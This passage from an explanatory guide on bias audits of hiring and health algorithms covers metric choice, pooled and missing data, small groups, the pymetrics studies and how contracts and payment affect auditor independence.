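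The Justice Department went further in June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability regardless of an employer's likely intent. On its reading, disparate impact matters only as a way to detect practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. Employers would need to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose, and common requirements such as aptitude tests would be presumed job-related.

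This is the government's interpretation, and it has not changed the statute. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC, and Zheliabovskii's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026) explains that workers can still sue. The EEOC also plans to withdraw its interpretation of the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. In July, National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) gave target dates of November 2026 for the final rule and January 2027 for it to take effect. Withdrawal would remove the EEOC's accepted method for proving that a test is job-related, but employers would still have to prove it when a worker sued. Courts might also keep using the same principles.

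State and local governments can enforce their own laws, though the executive order tells the Attorney General to look for grounds on which federal law might override them. An employer with staff in several states may face a stricter standard in one of them than under federal policy. An auditor can therefore still use 0.8 as a benchmark, but should state its source and avoid calling a lower ratio a violation.

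### When groups differ in qualifications

The Office of Legal Counsel's main objection applies to audits as well as lawsuits. The office argues that almost every job requirement affects some group more than another, often for innocent reasons, and that employers under pressure to avoid disparities will make decisions based on race. It cites New Haven's fire department, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself discrimination.

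The objection is correct that an impact ratio cannot show why selection rates differ. In the worked example, the ratio of 0.5 came entirely from the difference in base rates, but an auditor who saw only the selection rates could not tell this system from one that rejected qualified members of group B.

Defenders of the doctrine answer that it has never condemned disparities alone. The National Women's Law Center (2026) says the law forbids practices that exclude qualified workers without a legitimate business need. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, likewise argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. To answer that question, an auditor needs evidence about qualifications, such as a study of whether high scorers do the job better.

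But the measure of qualification may itself be biased. Suppose that 400 people in group B are qualified, but managers wrongly rate 150 of them as unqualified. A developer trains the system on those ratings, and it selects 200 of the 250 who were rated qualified but only 10 of the other 150. An auditor who uses the same ratings will report a true positive rate of 80%, equal to group A's, although the system has selected only 210 of the 400 qualified people, or 52.5%. An auditor who compared only error rates would miss this bias, but the impact ratio would at least give them a reason to investigate.

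### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented example of a biased outcome measure comes from medicine. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) audited a commercial algorithm that helped to choose patients for a programme that gave people with complex needs more attention from nurses and more appointments. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the next year, on the assumption that the sickest patients would cost the most. It did not use race as an input.

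The researchers had records from one large academic hospital for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients, including the algorithm's scores, the patients' medical costs and their later health. They checked calibration against both cost and illness. The algorithm was well calibrated for cost, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. It was poorly calibrated for illness. At the 97th percentile of scores, above which the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

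The reason was that the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers attributed this partly to barriers such as transport and time off work, and partly to how doctors treat Black patients. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

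Black patients made up about 12% of the patients in the study and 17.7% of those automatically put forward, so an auditor who compared only selection rates would have wrongly concluded that the algorithm favoured them.

The researchers then trained new models on the same kind of data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% when the model predicted cost and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the target, which a developer might treat as a technical detail, nearly doubled the share of Black patients in that group.

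They also took the results to the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Across all scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working together without payment, the researchers and the developer tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The test used existing records, so it shows that the developer could fix most of the problem but not how many patients later received better care.

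The hospital audit succeeded because the records contained a second measure of need. An auditor who had only the cost data would have found the algorithm well calibrated. Hiring records rarely contain a measure as good as a blood test, but an auditor can compare managers' ratings with sales figures, error rates or how long people stay in the job. Each may be biased in its own way. If the measures differ on which group performs better, the auditor should report that.

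### Rules for choosing metrics

With several metrics, groups and cut-offs available, someone who wants a good result can usually find one. Gerchick and colleagues use the term "discrimination-hacking" for selecting data or models that make a system look less biased than it is. An auditor can guard against this, and against the same temptation in themselves, by making these choices before seeing any results:

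1. Decide which error does the most harm, and to whom. For a job screener this is usually the rejection of qualified people, so the true positive rate is the natural choice if the data allow it. For a score that keeps people in jail, it is the false positive rate. For a programme that rations help, compare how much need people with the same score have.
2. Find out whose true outcomes are available and who recorded them. If the employer knows only how its own hires performed, don't promise a true positive rate. Name a second outcome measure where one exists.
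3. Measure at the cut-off that the employer uses. Under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires yearly bias audits of some hiring tools, auditors of scoring tools report how many people in each group scored above the median. That may reveal little about an employer that interviews only the top 5%.
4. Name one main metric and the result that will count as a failure, with both a minimum gap and a significance test. State how many comparisons the audit will make and how it will correct for them.
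5. Estimate the base rates and work out which metrics cannot be equal. Say in advance which one takes priority and why, so that nobody can switch to a more flattering one later.
6. Commit to publishing the number of people selected and rejected in each group, split by true outcome where the data exist. Readers who prefer another metric can then calculate it themselves.
7. Add these choices to the audit's dated plan. If the results suggest a further analysis, run it, but label it as an addition.

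## Handling pooled data, missing records and small groups

Suppose an employer uses the same screener for a finance job and a warehouse job, and 100 white and 100 Black applicants apply for each.

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.625 |
| Warehouse job | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.625 |
| Both jobs together | 130 of 200 | 130 of 200 | 1.0 |

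An auditor who combined the data for the two jobs would report perfect equality, although each job is far below the 0.8 threshold and the gap in each is too large to attribute to chance (z = 4.4). The combined figure is arithmetically correct, but it doesn't describe either job.

Pooling can also dilute a gap. If nine of ten equally sized jobs have a 60% selection rate for each group, and the tenth has a rate of 60% for white applicants but 30% for Black applicants, the pooled ratio is 0.95.

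Pooling can create a gap that doesn't exist in any single job. Suppose a screener advances 80% of both male and female applicants for one job and 20% of both for another. If 80 men and 20 women apply for the first job, and 20 men and 80 women for the second, the screener advances 68 of 100 men and 32 of 100 women. The pooled ratio is 0.47, though men and women had equal chances in each job. An auditor can remove this false gap by calculating the difference within each job and then averaging. The 30-point differences in the finance and warehouse jobs would still cancel out in that average, so the auditor also has to report each job separately.

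US federal guidelines assess adverse impact job by job, but New York City's Local Law 144 lets auditors pool data from several employers. Under the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-302 Data Requirements*, an employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' data if that employer contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) adds that the employers can have been hiring for different types of position.

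### The pymetrics results, position by position

Bommasani and colleagues analyzed 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions, dating from December 2018 to December 2022. They first pooled all the applications and found no ratio below 0.8 for any racial group, as researchers at pymetrics had found in an earlier pooled study. They then tested each position separately.

| Group | Pooled recommendation rate | Pooled ratio | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected for multiple tests |
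|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.62%) |

The 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or about 488 per position. These applications were 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* gives the 26% as a share of applicants, but the paper gives it as a share of applications.) If the software had recommended Black and Asian applicants to the affected positions at the same rate as the most recommended group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320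 from Asian applicants would have advanced.

Adverse impact on Black applicants varied by occupation. Among the positions the researchers could classify, they found it in 8 of 48 in computing and mathematics, 16 of 115 in business and finance, and 2 of 64 in sales.

Stanford HAI explains the contrast between the pooled and separate results with an imaginary tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rejects them for finance jobs. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Q&A*, that this was "roughly the pattern we found". But the counts suggest a less symmetrical pattern, since White applicants faced adverse impact in only 4 positions. Large reversals against them were therefore rare, and much of the masking probably came from the many positions with small gaps, which diluted the larger gaps in the pooled data.

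### Which positions the study could test

Following federal guidance, Bommasani and colleagues tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. This left 772 positions, or 44% of the total, with a result for Black applicants.

A minimum of 30 applicants prevents the most extreme results but doesn't make a test sensitive. Suppose 15 white and 15 Black applicants apply, and the software recommends about 60% of the white applicants and 42% of the Black applicants. The ratio is 0.7, but z is only about 1.0. At those rates, z would reach 1.96 only with about 60 applicants from each group. As the researchers describe it, the minimum also counts everyone who reported a race, so a position could qualify with only two or three Black applicants. The study would rarely detect adverse impact in such a position but would still count it among the 772. The true share of positions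 where a ratio below 0.8 reflects more than chance may therefore be higher than 10.62%.

Race was missing for 59.83% of applicants. Employers could decide whether pymetrics asked for it, and some had already collected it themselves. pymetrics told Wilson and colleagues in 2020 that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey, which suggests that many of the applicants with no recorded race never saw the question.

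The reason for a gap in the records affects what an auditor can conclude. If an employer blocked the question about race, its positions drop out of the study, but the ratios for other positions are still correct. If applicants chose not to answer, the ratio for their own position may be wrong, because they may have scored differently from those who answered. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact, since some affected applicants did not report a race and some affected positions fell below the minimum. That is a safe conclusion about the number of people affected, but the percentage of positions with adverse impact could be too high or too low, because nobody knows whether the untested positions resemble the tested ones.

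The study also applied an American standard to applicants worldwide. Only 16% reported living in the United States, more than half gave no country, and the most common city was London. The 10.62% is therefore not the share of American jobs that a US regulator might investigate.

### Correcting for hundreds of tests

In a simple comparison of two groups, z would exceed 1.96 against Black applicants in about 2.5% of the 772 positions, or about 19 of them, even if the software treated everyone equally. The requirement for a ratio below 0.8 removes some of these false alarms, but using the best-performing group in each position as the benchmark adds others, because a group may do best by luck.

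The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which compares each p-value with a limit based on its rank. For example, an auditor might test five jobs and get p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30, four of which are below 0.05. The auditor compares the smallest with one-fifth of 0.05 (0.01), the next with two-fifths (0.02), and so on up to 0.05 itself. The largest p-value within its limit is 0.028, which is below 0.03. The auditor counts that job and every job with a smaller p-value as findings, three in total. Dividing 0.05 by the number of tests is simpler, but with 772 positions this would set the threshold at about 0.00006 and miss many real gaps.

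The correction removed 54 positions from the count for Black applicants because the evidence for them was too weak to support a finding in a study of this size, but it did not clear them. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected results may matter just as much for enforcement, because a regulator can choose which employers to investigate. An employer with one position should likewise look at its own ratio and z, regardless of the results for the other 771. A researcher estimating how common the problem is should use the corrected figure.

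### Why the 2020 and 2026 results can both be true

The check that passed the 2020 audit tested models on past players before release, while the 2026 study examined the people who later applied.

Suppose a model recommends 60% of the white players in the test group and 50% of the Black players. The ratio is 0.83, so pymetrics releases the model. But the people who apply for a finance job are not a random sample of past players. If the white applicants play more like the employer's current analysts than white players generally do, the model might recommend 70% of them and still only 50% of the Black applicants. The ratio would then fall to 0.71, even though pymetrics ran the check and the model hasn't changed.

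Bana guesses that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race, and points out that employers' existing staff, on whom pymetrics trained the models, are probably not very diverse. She stresses that the study contains no causal evidence.

A breakdown in the process could also explain some of the results. Wilson and colleagues examined only seven client projects, and neither team audited the yearly checks that should have caught models performing badly on real applicants. An auditor with access to both sets of data could run the models behind the 82 positions on the original test groups to distinguish a breakdown in the process from a difference between players and applicants. Models that failed there would point to a breakdown.

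A later audit has not resolved the question. In July 2025 BABL AI reviewed tests that Harver, which now sells the pymetrics games, had run on its own data from 2024. According to the summary in pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, selection rates for the four large racial groups ranged from 53.9% for Asian applicants to 59.0% for Black applicants. All the reported ratios are above 0.9, and pymetrics concludes that its assessments are fair. But these figures pool every model, as did the 2026 figures that showed no adverse impact. The models may have improved since 2022, but pooled figures cannot show whether they have.

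The summary labels ratios from 0.9 to 1.0 "No Evidence of Bias", which is too strong. The gap between Asian and Black applicants is well within the four-fifths rule, but its z-score is about 12, so it is almost certainly not due to chance.

### What pooled data can show about individuals

Separate tests of each position cannot show whether the same people are failing everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10% of the people who applied to four positions received no recommendation from any of them. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, and the decisions were independent, about 3% would be rejected by all four. The researchers used a more careful baseline, based on each position's actual rejection rate, and found more of these "systemic rejections" than it predicted at every number of applications. Among people who applied to ten positions, the rate was 4%,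 or about 21 of only 522 people.

Part of the explanation is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days and used 42 of its models for more than one employer, so some people received the same score twice. The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models, but applicants would have to try 25 models to bring the chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

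For comparison, the researchers used an experiment that had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment closely fitted the independent baseline. The researchers suggest that shared algorithms may explain the difference, but variation in applicants' ability could also explain it. The experiment's designers had made the résumés about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and even accurate, independent assessors would tend to reject the same weak candidates. The pymetrics data contained no separate measure of applicants' quality with which to test this explanation.

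### Missing and invented data in New York

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports containing 116 audits that companies had published under Local Law 144 between July 2023 and early November 2024. In 62% of the audits, they could not identify which job the employer used the tool for. Several employers had posted identical figures for HireVue tools, apparently from the same analysis, so readers could not tell how much of the evidence came from any one employer.

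Auditors may use "test data" when there are too few real records, and the city sets no requirements for it. About 16% of the reports used test data, and another 9% did not make clear what kind of data they used. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Such scores have no connection to how the tool treats anyone, and with enough of them every group will score about equally well. In another audit, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

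Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, always in comparisons by race or by race and sex together. In an earlier study of 13 audits, Lucas Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because a single audit may report 20 ratios. If each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 56% of audits would contain at least one that did. Neither percentage takes account of chance, so the 53% does not mean that half of the tools were biased.

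In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered those with recorded data. The Rules of the City of New York require auditors to state the number of people in the unknown category, but not how many of them the tool selected.

### Putting bounds on missing records

An auditor can calculate how much the missing applicants might change a result. Gerchick and colleagues did this one group at a time. They assumed that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group, and that the tool had either rejected or selected every one of them. If the tool selected s of the group's n known applicants and there are x unknown applicants, the group's true selection rate lies between

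s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Dividing both by the highest group's selection rate gives bounds on the impact ratio. Suppose the tool selected 90 of 200 known Black applicants, or 45%, and the highest group's rate is 50%. The reported ratio is 0.90. If 50 applicants lack data, the lowest possible rate is 90/250, or 36%, and the highest is 140/250, or 56%. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.72 to 1.12. (Above 1, Black applicants would themselves be the most selected group.)

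By this method, 70% of the impact ratios in the New York audits could have been below 0.8. The figure is a warning about the data, not an estimate of how many tools are biased. The method assumes for each group in turn that all 50 unknown applicants belong to it, which is unlikely for any one group and impossible for all of them at once. Unknown applicants have the greatest effect on the results for small groups. If an audit includes only five known Native Hawaiian applicants, adding 50 unknown ones could put the group's selection rate almost anywhere.

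When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the known ones, the share of ratios that could fall below 0.8 dropped to 28%. They doubted this assumption too, because people who withhold their race may differ from those who report it.

The table shows how the range in the example changes with the assumptions. The second and third rows use the number of unknown applicants the tool selected (here 24 of the 50), which the auditor usually has.

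| Assumption about the 50 unknown applicants | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All are Black, and the tool treated them all alike | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| The tool selected 24, any of them may be Black, and the highest group's rate stays at 50% | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| The tool selected 24, and the rest may belong to the highest group (100 of 200 known applicants selected) | 0.72 | 1.15 |
| Ten are Black, and the highest group's rate stays at 50% | 0.86 | 0.95 |

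Knowing the outcomes narrows the range only if the highest group's rate stays fixed. In the third row, the unknown applicants can lower one group's rate while raising the other's. The formula above ignores this, so its bounds are slightly too narrow in this respect, though extreme in another. An auditor should publish both the widest range and a more plausible one, and justify the narrower assumption.

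### Inferring race from names

Some auditors fill the gap by guessing each applicant's race, typically from a surname, sometimes together with an address. New York does not accept inferred data as historical data. HackerRank lacked demographic records for its software that detects plagiarism in coding tests, so it tested the software for bias with inferred labels. The auditor who reviewed this testing warned that the city would probably treat the data as test data, according to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results of the HackerRank's Plagiarism Detection System*. (For this tool the ratio also has to be read in reverse, because the system "selects" people whom it suspects of cheating.)

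Wrong guesses about race tend to hide a disparity. Suppose a screener advances 600 of 1,000 white applicants and 400 of 1,000 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. If the method mislabels a quarter of each group at random, the group it labels Black contains 750 Black applicants, 300 of whom advanced, and 250 white applicants, 150 of whom advanced, for a selection rate of 45%. The same calculation gives 55% for the group it labels white. The measured ratio rises to 0.82, so a screener that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass.

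Errors in inferring race from names can be systematic. Names that clearly signal race also tend to signal class, so a method that recognises only the most distinctive Black names may compare poorer Black applicants with white applicants of all backgrounds, which could exaggerate the measured gap between the two groups.

Inferring race can still help an auditor check whether missing data might have changed a conclusion. The auditor can first test the method on applicants who reported their race, measure its errors for each group, and correct for them, though the errors may differ among people who did not answer. Bommasani and colleagues could not have done this because they had no names and their agreement with pymetrics forbade them to identify anyone. An auditor who does infer race should report those results separately from results based on self-reported race.

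### Groups that are too small to test

Local Law 144 lets an auditor leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the exclusion and still publish the group's size and selection rate. Gerchick and colleagues found that the excluded groups were often Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, and American Indians and Alaska Natives.

Small groups need care because their selection rates are imprecise. If a tool selects 5 of 10 applicants, the 95% confidence interval for its selection rate runs from about 19% to 81%. But a percentage of all applicants is a poor way to decide which groups are too small, because 2% of 500 applicants is 10 people, while 2% of 150,000 is 3,000.

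The rule can hide a measurable disparity, as the 2025 pymetrics audit shows. The audit gave no ratio for people of two or more races, who made up 1.6% of those in its race table. There were 2,440 of them, enough to estimate their selection rate of 52.7% to within about two percentage points. Their ratio to Black applicants, the benchmark group, would have been 0.89, which falls in the band pymetrics labels "Evidence of Bias above Legal Threshold".

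Including a tiny group can also distort other groups' results, because its selection rate may become the benchmark. In the same audit, the highest selection rate in the table of race and sex combined was 64.5%, for American Indian and Alaska Native women. That group had only 138 people, so the margin of error is about eight percentage points. If the auditors had used that rate as the benchmark, the ratio for Asian women would have dropped from 0.92 to 0.83.

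Auditors choose the benchmark group differently. In 54% of the New York audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the benchmark is always the highest rate. One auditor had apparently chosen the benchmark only from groups above the 2% threshold. It is better to set a minimum number of people for the benchmark before seeing the results, and to publish a count and a confidence interval for every group, whatever its size. An auditor can also combine several years of data for the same job if the tool has not changed. Merging unrelated small groups into "other" brings back the problem of pooling.

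### Combinations of race and sex

Local Law 144 requires ratios for combinations of race and sex, which the 2020 pymetrics audit left out. Bommasani and colleagues tested these combinations and found adverse impact on Black women in 56 positions (8.5% of those tested) and on Black men in 71 (9.7%). When they tested sex alone, they found adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one. They concluded that the disparities were associated with race and differed little between men and women of the same race.

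The share of people affected was higher when the researchers tested race and sex together. About 51% of Black women had applied to at least one position with adverse impact on Black women, and 41% of Black men to at least one with adverse impact on Black men, compared with 31% when the researchers tested race alone. Some of this increase may come from the method, because splitting each race by sex creates more and smaller groups. The highest rate among many small groups is likely to exceed the highest among a few large ones, even if the software treats them all alike. The average ratio for Black applicants across positions was 0.84 by race alone, and about 0.80 for Black women and 0.81 for Black men.

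An auditor can check how much the choice of benchmark affects the results by also comparing each combined group with a fixed group, for example Black women with white men. Splitting the data leaves fewer people in each test, so finding no disparity for Black women in a position with few applicants is weak evidence of equal treatment. If only 12 Black women applied, the auditor should report how many the tool selected and say that 12 applicants are too few to support a conclusion.

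## Protecting the auditor's independence

An auditor with good data and a sensible metric may still hesitate to report a bad result, even without a bribe or threat, if the developer is paying for the work or might share more data next year. A researcher who hopes for another year of records might call an impact ratio of 0.79 "borderline", or recheck troubling results more often than reassuring ones. The table lists the main ways a developer can influence an audit, deliberately or not.

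| What the developer does | Safeguard | Limit of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the auditor | A regulator or funder assigns one, ideally at random | It needs several qualified auditors and a developer who can't refuse |
| Pays the auditor | A fixed fee goes to the university, and all of it arrives before the auditor reports anything | The auditor may still hope for the next contract |
| Sets the scope | The auditor publishes the exclusions and who asked for them | Readers learn of the gap, but nobody fills it |
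| Selects the data | The auditor draws the sample from a full list | The developer may leave items off the list |
| Learns the tests in advance | The auditor keeps them secret and works on a separate computer | Requests for data and technical help give hints |
| Controls later access | The contract guarantees access until after publication | It seldom covers the next study |
| Offers joint authorship or future work | The auditors publish their own report and accept no other work from the developer for a set period | Informal hopes are hard to police, and few people do this work |

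A contract can include only some of these safeguards. The developer has usually chosen the auditor before they negotiate terms, perhaps after talking to other auditors who asked for more safeguards.

### The two pymetrics agreements

The researchers behind both academic studies of pymetrics published their agreements with the company. Northeastern University made the first agreement in March 2020. The second covers the data that Bommasani and colleagues used in their 2026 study.

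| | 2020 audit | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the university | $104,465 in three instalments | None mentioned |
| Purpose | To test whether released models meet the four-fifths rule | To see whether different models favour and reject the same people, plus "various group-level analyses" |
| Early ending by either side | 90 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
| Deletion of the data | Within 24 hours of July 31, 2020 | Within 24 hours of the end of access, on December 31, 2025 |
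| Other uses of the data | Forbidden | Only with the company's written consent |

Under the 2020 contract, the lead researcher, Christo Wilson, alone decided how to carry out the work. Northeastern had final editorial control of the report, as long as it covered the purpose, methods and findings. pymetrics could suggest a format and distribute the finished report, but could not edit it. The auditors had less freedom to choose what question to investigate, because the contract set the four-fifths rule as the definition of fairness.

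The later agreement defined its purpose much more loosely. It mainly covered whether the same applicants fail everywhere, but the phrase "various group-level analyses" also allowed the position-by-position test of racial disparities. An auditor who expects to investigate unexpected findings should ask for similar wording.

The 2020 contract also required Wilson to sign a non-compete agreement before starting. A company that shows its source code to an outsider has good reason to ask for one, but very few people can do this work, and a broad agreement could stop one of them from auditing rival vendors. An auditor should make sure the agreement forbids helping to build a competing product but not auditing one. Wilson and colleagues published their agreement, along with the budget and the work plan.

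Northeastern let pymetrics use its name and logo in a first press release announcing the audit and its purpose. The company could therefore gain some credibility before anyone knew the result.

### When the money arrived

The summary of the 2020 audit report says that pymetrics made all payments "up-front". The body says that pymetrics paid in instalments over the project, all before the auditors delivered their findings. The contract supports the body's account, with about $34,822 due on signing, the same amount on April 30, and the rest within 30 days of July 31, the planned end of the research. The final report was due within 60 days of July 31.

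The summary is therefore wrong on a point that readers would use to judge the auditors' independence. Under the contract's timetable, pymetrics could have heard the main findings while it still owed a third of the fee, because the work plan included a meeting to discuss them once the research was over. The contract did not let the company withhold money over a bad result, and the auditors say they received the last payment before discussing the findings, but the contract did not guarantee that order. A better contract would bar the auditors from discussing findings, even informally, until they have received the last instalment.

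The money went to the university as a grant, not to the researchers personally. Wilson and colleagues valued this because it added institutional oversight. It protects well against private deals, but less well against the influence of hoped-for future grants, since universities want industry funding too.

pymetrics had little power to stop the audit once it was under way. The project was due to last about 18 weeks, and either side had to give 90 days' notice to end it without a breach of contract. Notice given after May 2 would have expired after the research was over. The 30 days in the later agreement are much weaker protection, especially as the researchers had to send the company progress reports. If pymetrics had disliked what it read, it could have stopped the analysis a month later. It could not have used this to suppress results the researchers already had, because their right to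 publish survived the end of the agreement.

### Keeping the tests secret

A developer that knows what an audit will test can prepare for it. Wilson and colleagues asked only general questions when pymetrics introduced them to the product. When they later needed technical help or more data, they did not explain why, and they report that the company's staff did not try to find out.

The secrecy was incomplete, however. The contract's work plan had already listed training data of 100% or 90% white men as something the auditors might use, and this became part of their attempt to defeat the fairness check. They also ran all their analysis on a virtual machine that pymetrics had set up, so the company could probably have logged their work. There is no evidence that pymetrics took advantage of either. Still, the contract could have specified only that the auditors would use synthetic data, which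 would have been enough for the company to approve the work without revealing the test.

### Company staff as co-authors

Four pymetrics employees are co-authors on the conference paper but not on the audit report. One of them is Kelly Trindel, whom the contract names as the company's scientific representative. Wilson and colleagues say the two sides agreed to write the paper after the audit had ended. According to a footnote, pymetrics contributed to the background, design and discussion but "did not materially author nor alter any audit methods or results".

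Company staff who co-write an audit paper can correct mistakes about the product and explain choices that puzzle an outsider, but readers can't tell which author wanted a particular sentence. For example, the conference paper reports that the auditors found no alternative model that outperformed pymetrics's original in fairness or predictive performance, and it omits the detailed results "for brevity". That reason is plausible for a conference paper, but readers can't rule out that an author with a commercial interest in the product preferred to leave them out. Because the auditors also published their own report, anyone can compare the two. Other auditors who write a paper with a developer should also publish their own report.

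### Deleting the data

Both agreements required the researchers to destroy the data within a day of a fixed date, even if they had not finished publishing. In 2020 the deletion was due up to two months before the final report. If pymetrics had disputed a figure in the draft, the auditors might not have been able to recalculate it.

In the later study, the gap came after the analysis. The researchers' access to the data ended on December 31, 2025, and they presented their paper in June 2026. Unless the two sides extended the agreement, the researchers had deleted their copy of the data about six months before most readers saw the results. The agreement also barred them from sharing the data without the company's consent.

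As a result, no outsider can now replicate the study without the company's help. A sceptic might want to know how many of the 82 positions with adverse impact on Black applicants had only a few Black applicants, or whether the pattern holds in the United States alone. Bommasani and colleagues can answer only if they saved the relevant totals. A vendor that disliked the findings could rerun the analysis and announce a different result, and nobody could check who was right.

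The data should be stored carefully and deleted only after others have had time to question the results. They record how more than three million people played psychological games, as well as the race and sex of many of them, and a leak becomes more likely the longer a university keeps them. The parties could set the deletion date two or three years after publication, or leave a sealed copy with an archive that neither of them controls.

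Publishing more totals would also help. To recalculate an impact ratio and its z-score, a reader needs only the numbers of applicants and recommendations in each of the two groups. A table of these counts for every position, with employers' names removed and the smallest numbers hidden, would let anyone check most of the findings on adverse impact. The study's agreement with pymetrics arguably allowed such a table, since it let the researchers disclose enough about the data to publish their results completely and accurately. Readers still couldn't check the finding that some people fail everywhere, because that requires each person's linked applications.

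### Should the developer pay?

Wilson and colleagues accepted that taking pymetrics's money would raise legitimate doubts about their objectivity. They took it, after asking other academics for advice, because they thought it would be worse if only unpaid audits counted as objective. Researchers and journalists without grants could not then afford to do audits, and unpaid work would exploit graduate students, who helped with this audit and have little power to refuse.

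These are good reasons to pay auditors, but they don't show that the audited company should be the one to pay. Money from a foundation or a government would support the same students. The difficulty is that there is not much of it. (The conference paper also acknowledges partial support from the US National Science Foundation, so pymetrics was not the only funder.)

The case against auditors taking payment from the companies they audit comes mainly from other industries. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so an honest audit could have cost the firm far more than the audit fee. Fixing the fee in advance does not remove this pressure because, as Brundage and colleagues point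 out, an auditor may still believe that future work or continued access to the system depends on a favourable result.

A university lab has less incentive to please the company it audits than an accounting firm does, since audits are rarely its main source of income. Academics also have an incentive to find discrimination, because papers that find it usually attract more attention than papers that don't. These two incentives don't reliably cancel out. A single audit for a fixed fee, with published terms, seems defensible where no neutral funder exists. A lab that audits the same vendor every year and comes to rely on the money is much closer to the position of Arthur Andersen, which earned large fees from Enron while auditing its accounts.

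### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher.

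The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system, 3ie, an organisation that evaluates development programmes, reports. The others went on hiring their own auditors. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
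- A central pool paid every auditor the same flat fee, which was high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency revisited a random sample of plants, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned a bonus for accurate reporting.

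Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because their owners could no longer count on a false report.

The size of the effect may not carry over to AI. The Gujarat auditors were commercial firms competing for business from the plants, whereas a university team usually has a reputation and a salary that don't depend on any one client. The reforms were also introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks. Finally, the plants had to be audited, but a software vendor could decline an audit by a randomly assigned professor.

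The design would fit New York's Local Law 144 much better, because the law requires audits, employers hire the auditors, and many audits use the same few formulas. The city could charge every employer a fee, assign auditors from an approved list, and pay a second team to repeat a random sample of the calculations from the original records.

An AI audit is in one way easier to back-check than a factory audit, because a dataset stays the same while a chimney's emissions change from day to day. But someone has to keep the data, and a contract that requires deletion within 24 hours rules out back-checks unless the company supplies the records again.

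### Independence by permission

Researchers who refuse a company's payment are still not independent if they need its consent. A study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election shows this. The study covered politics rather than bias, but an outside observer watched the collaboration and published an assessment of it.

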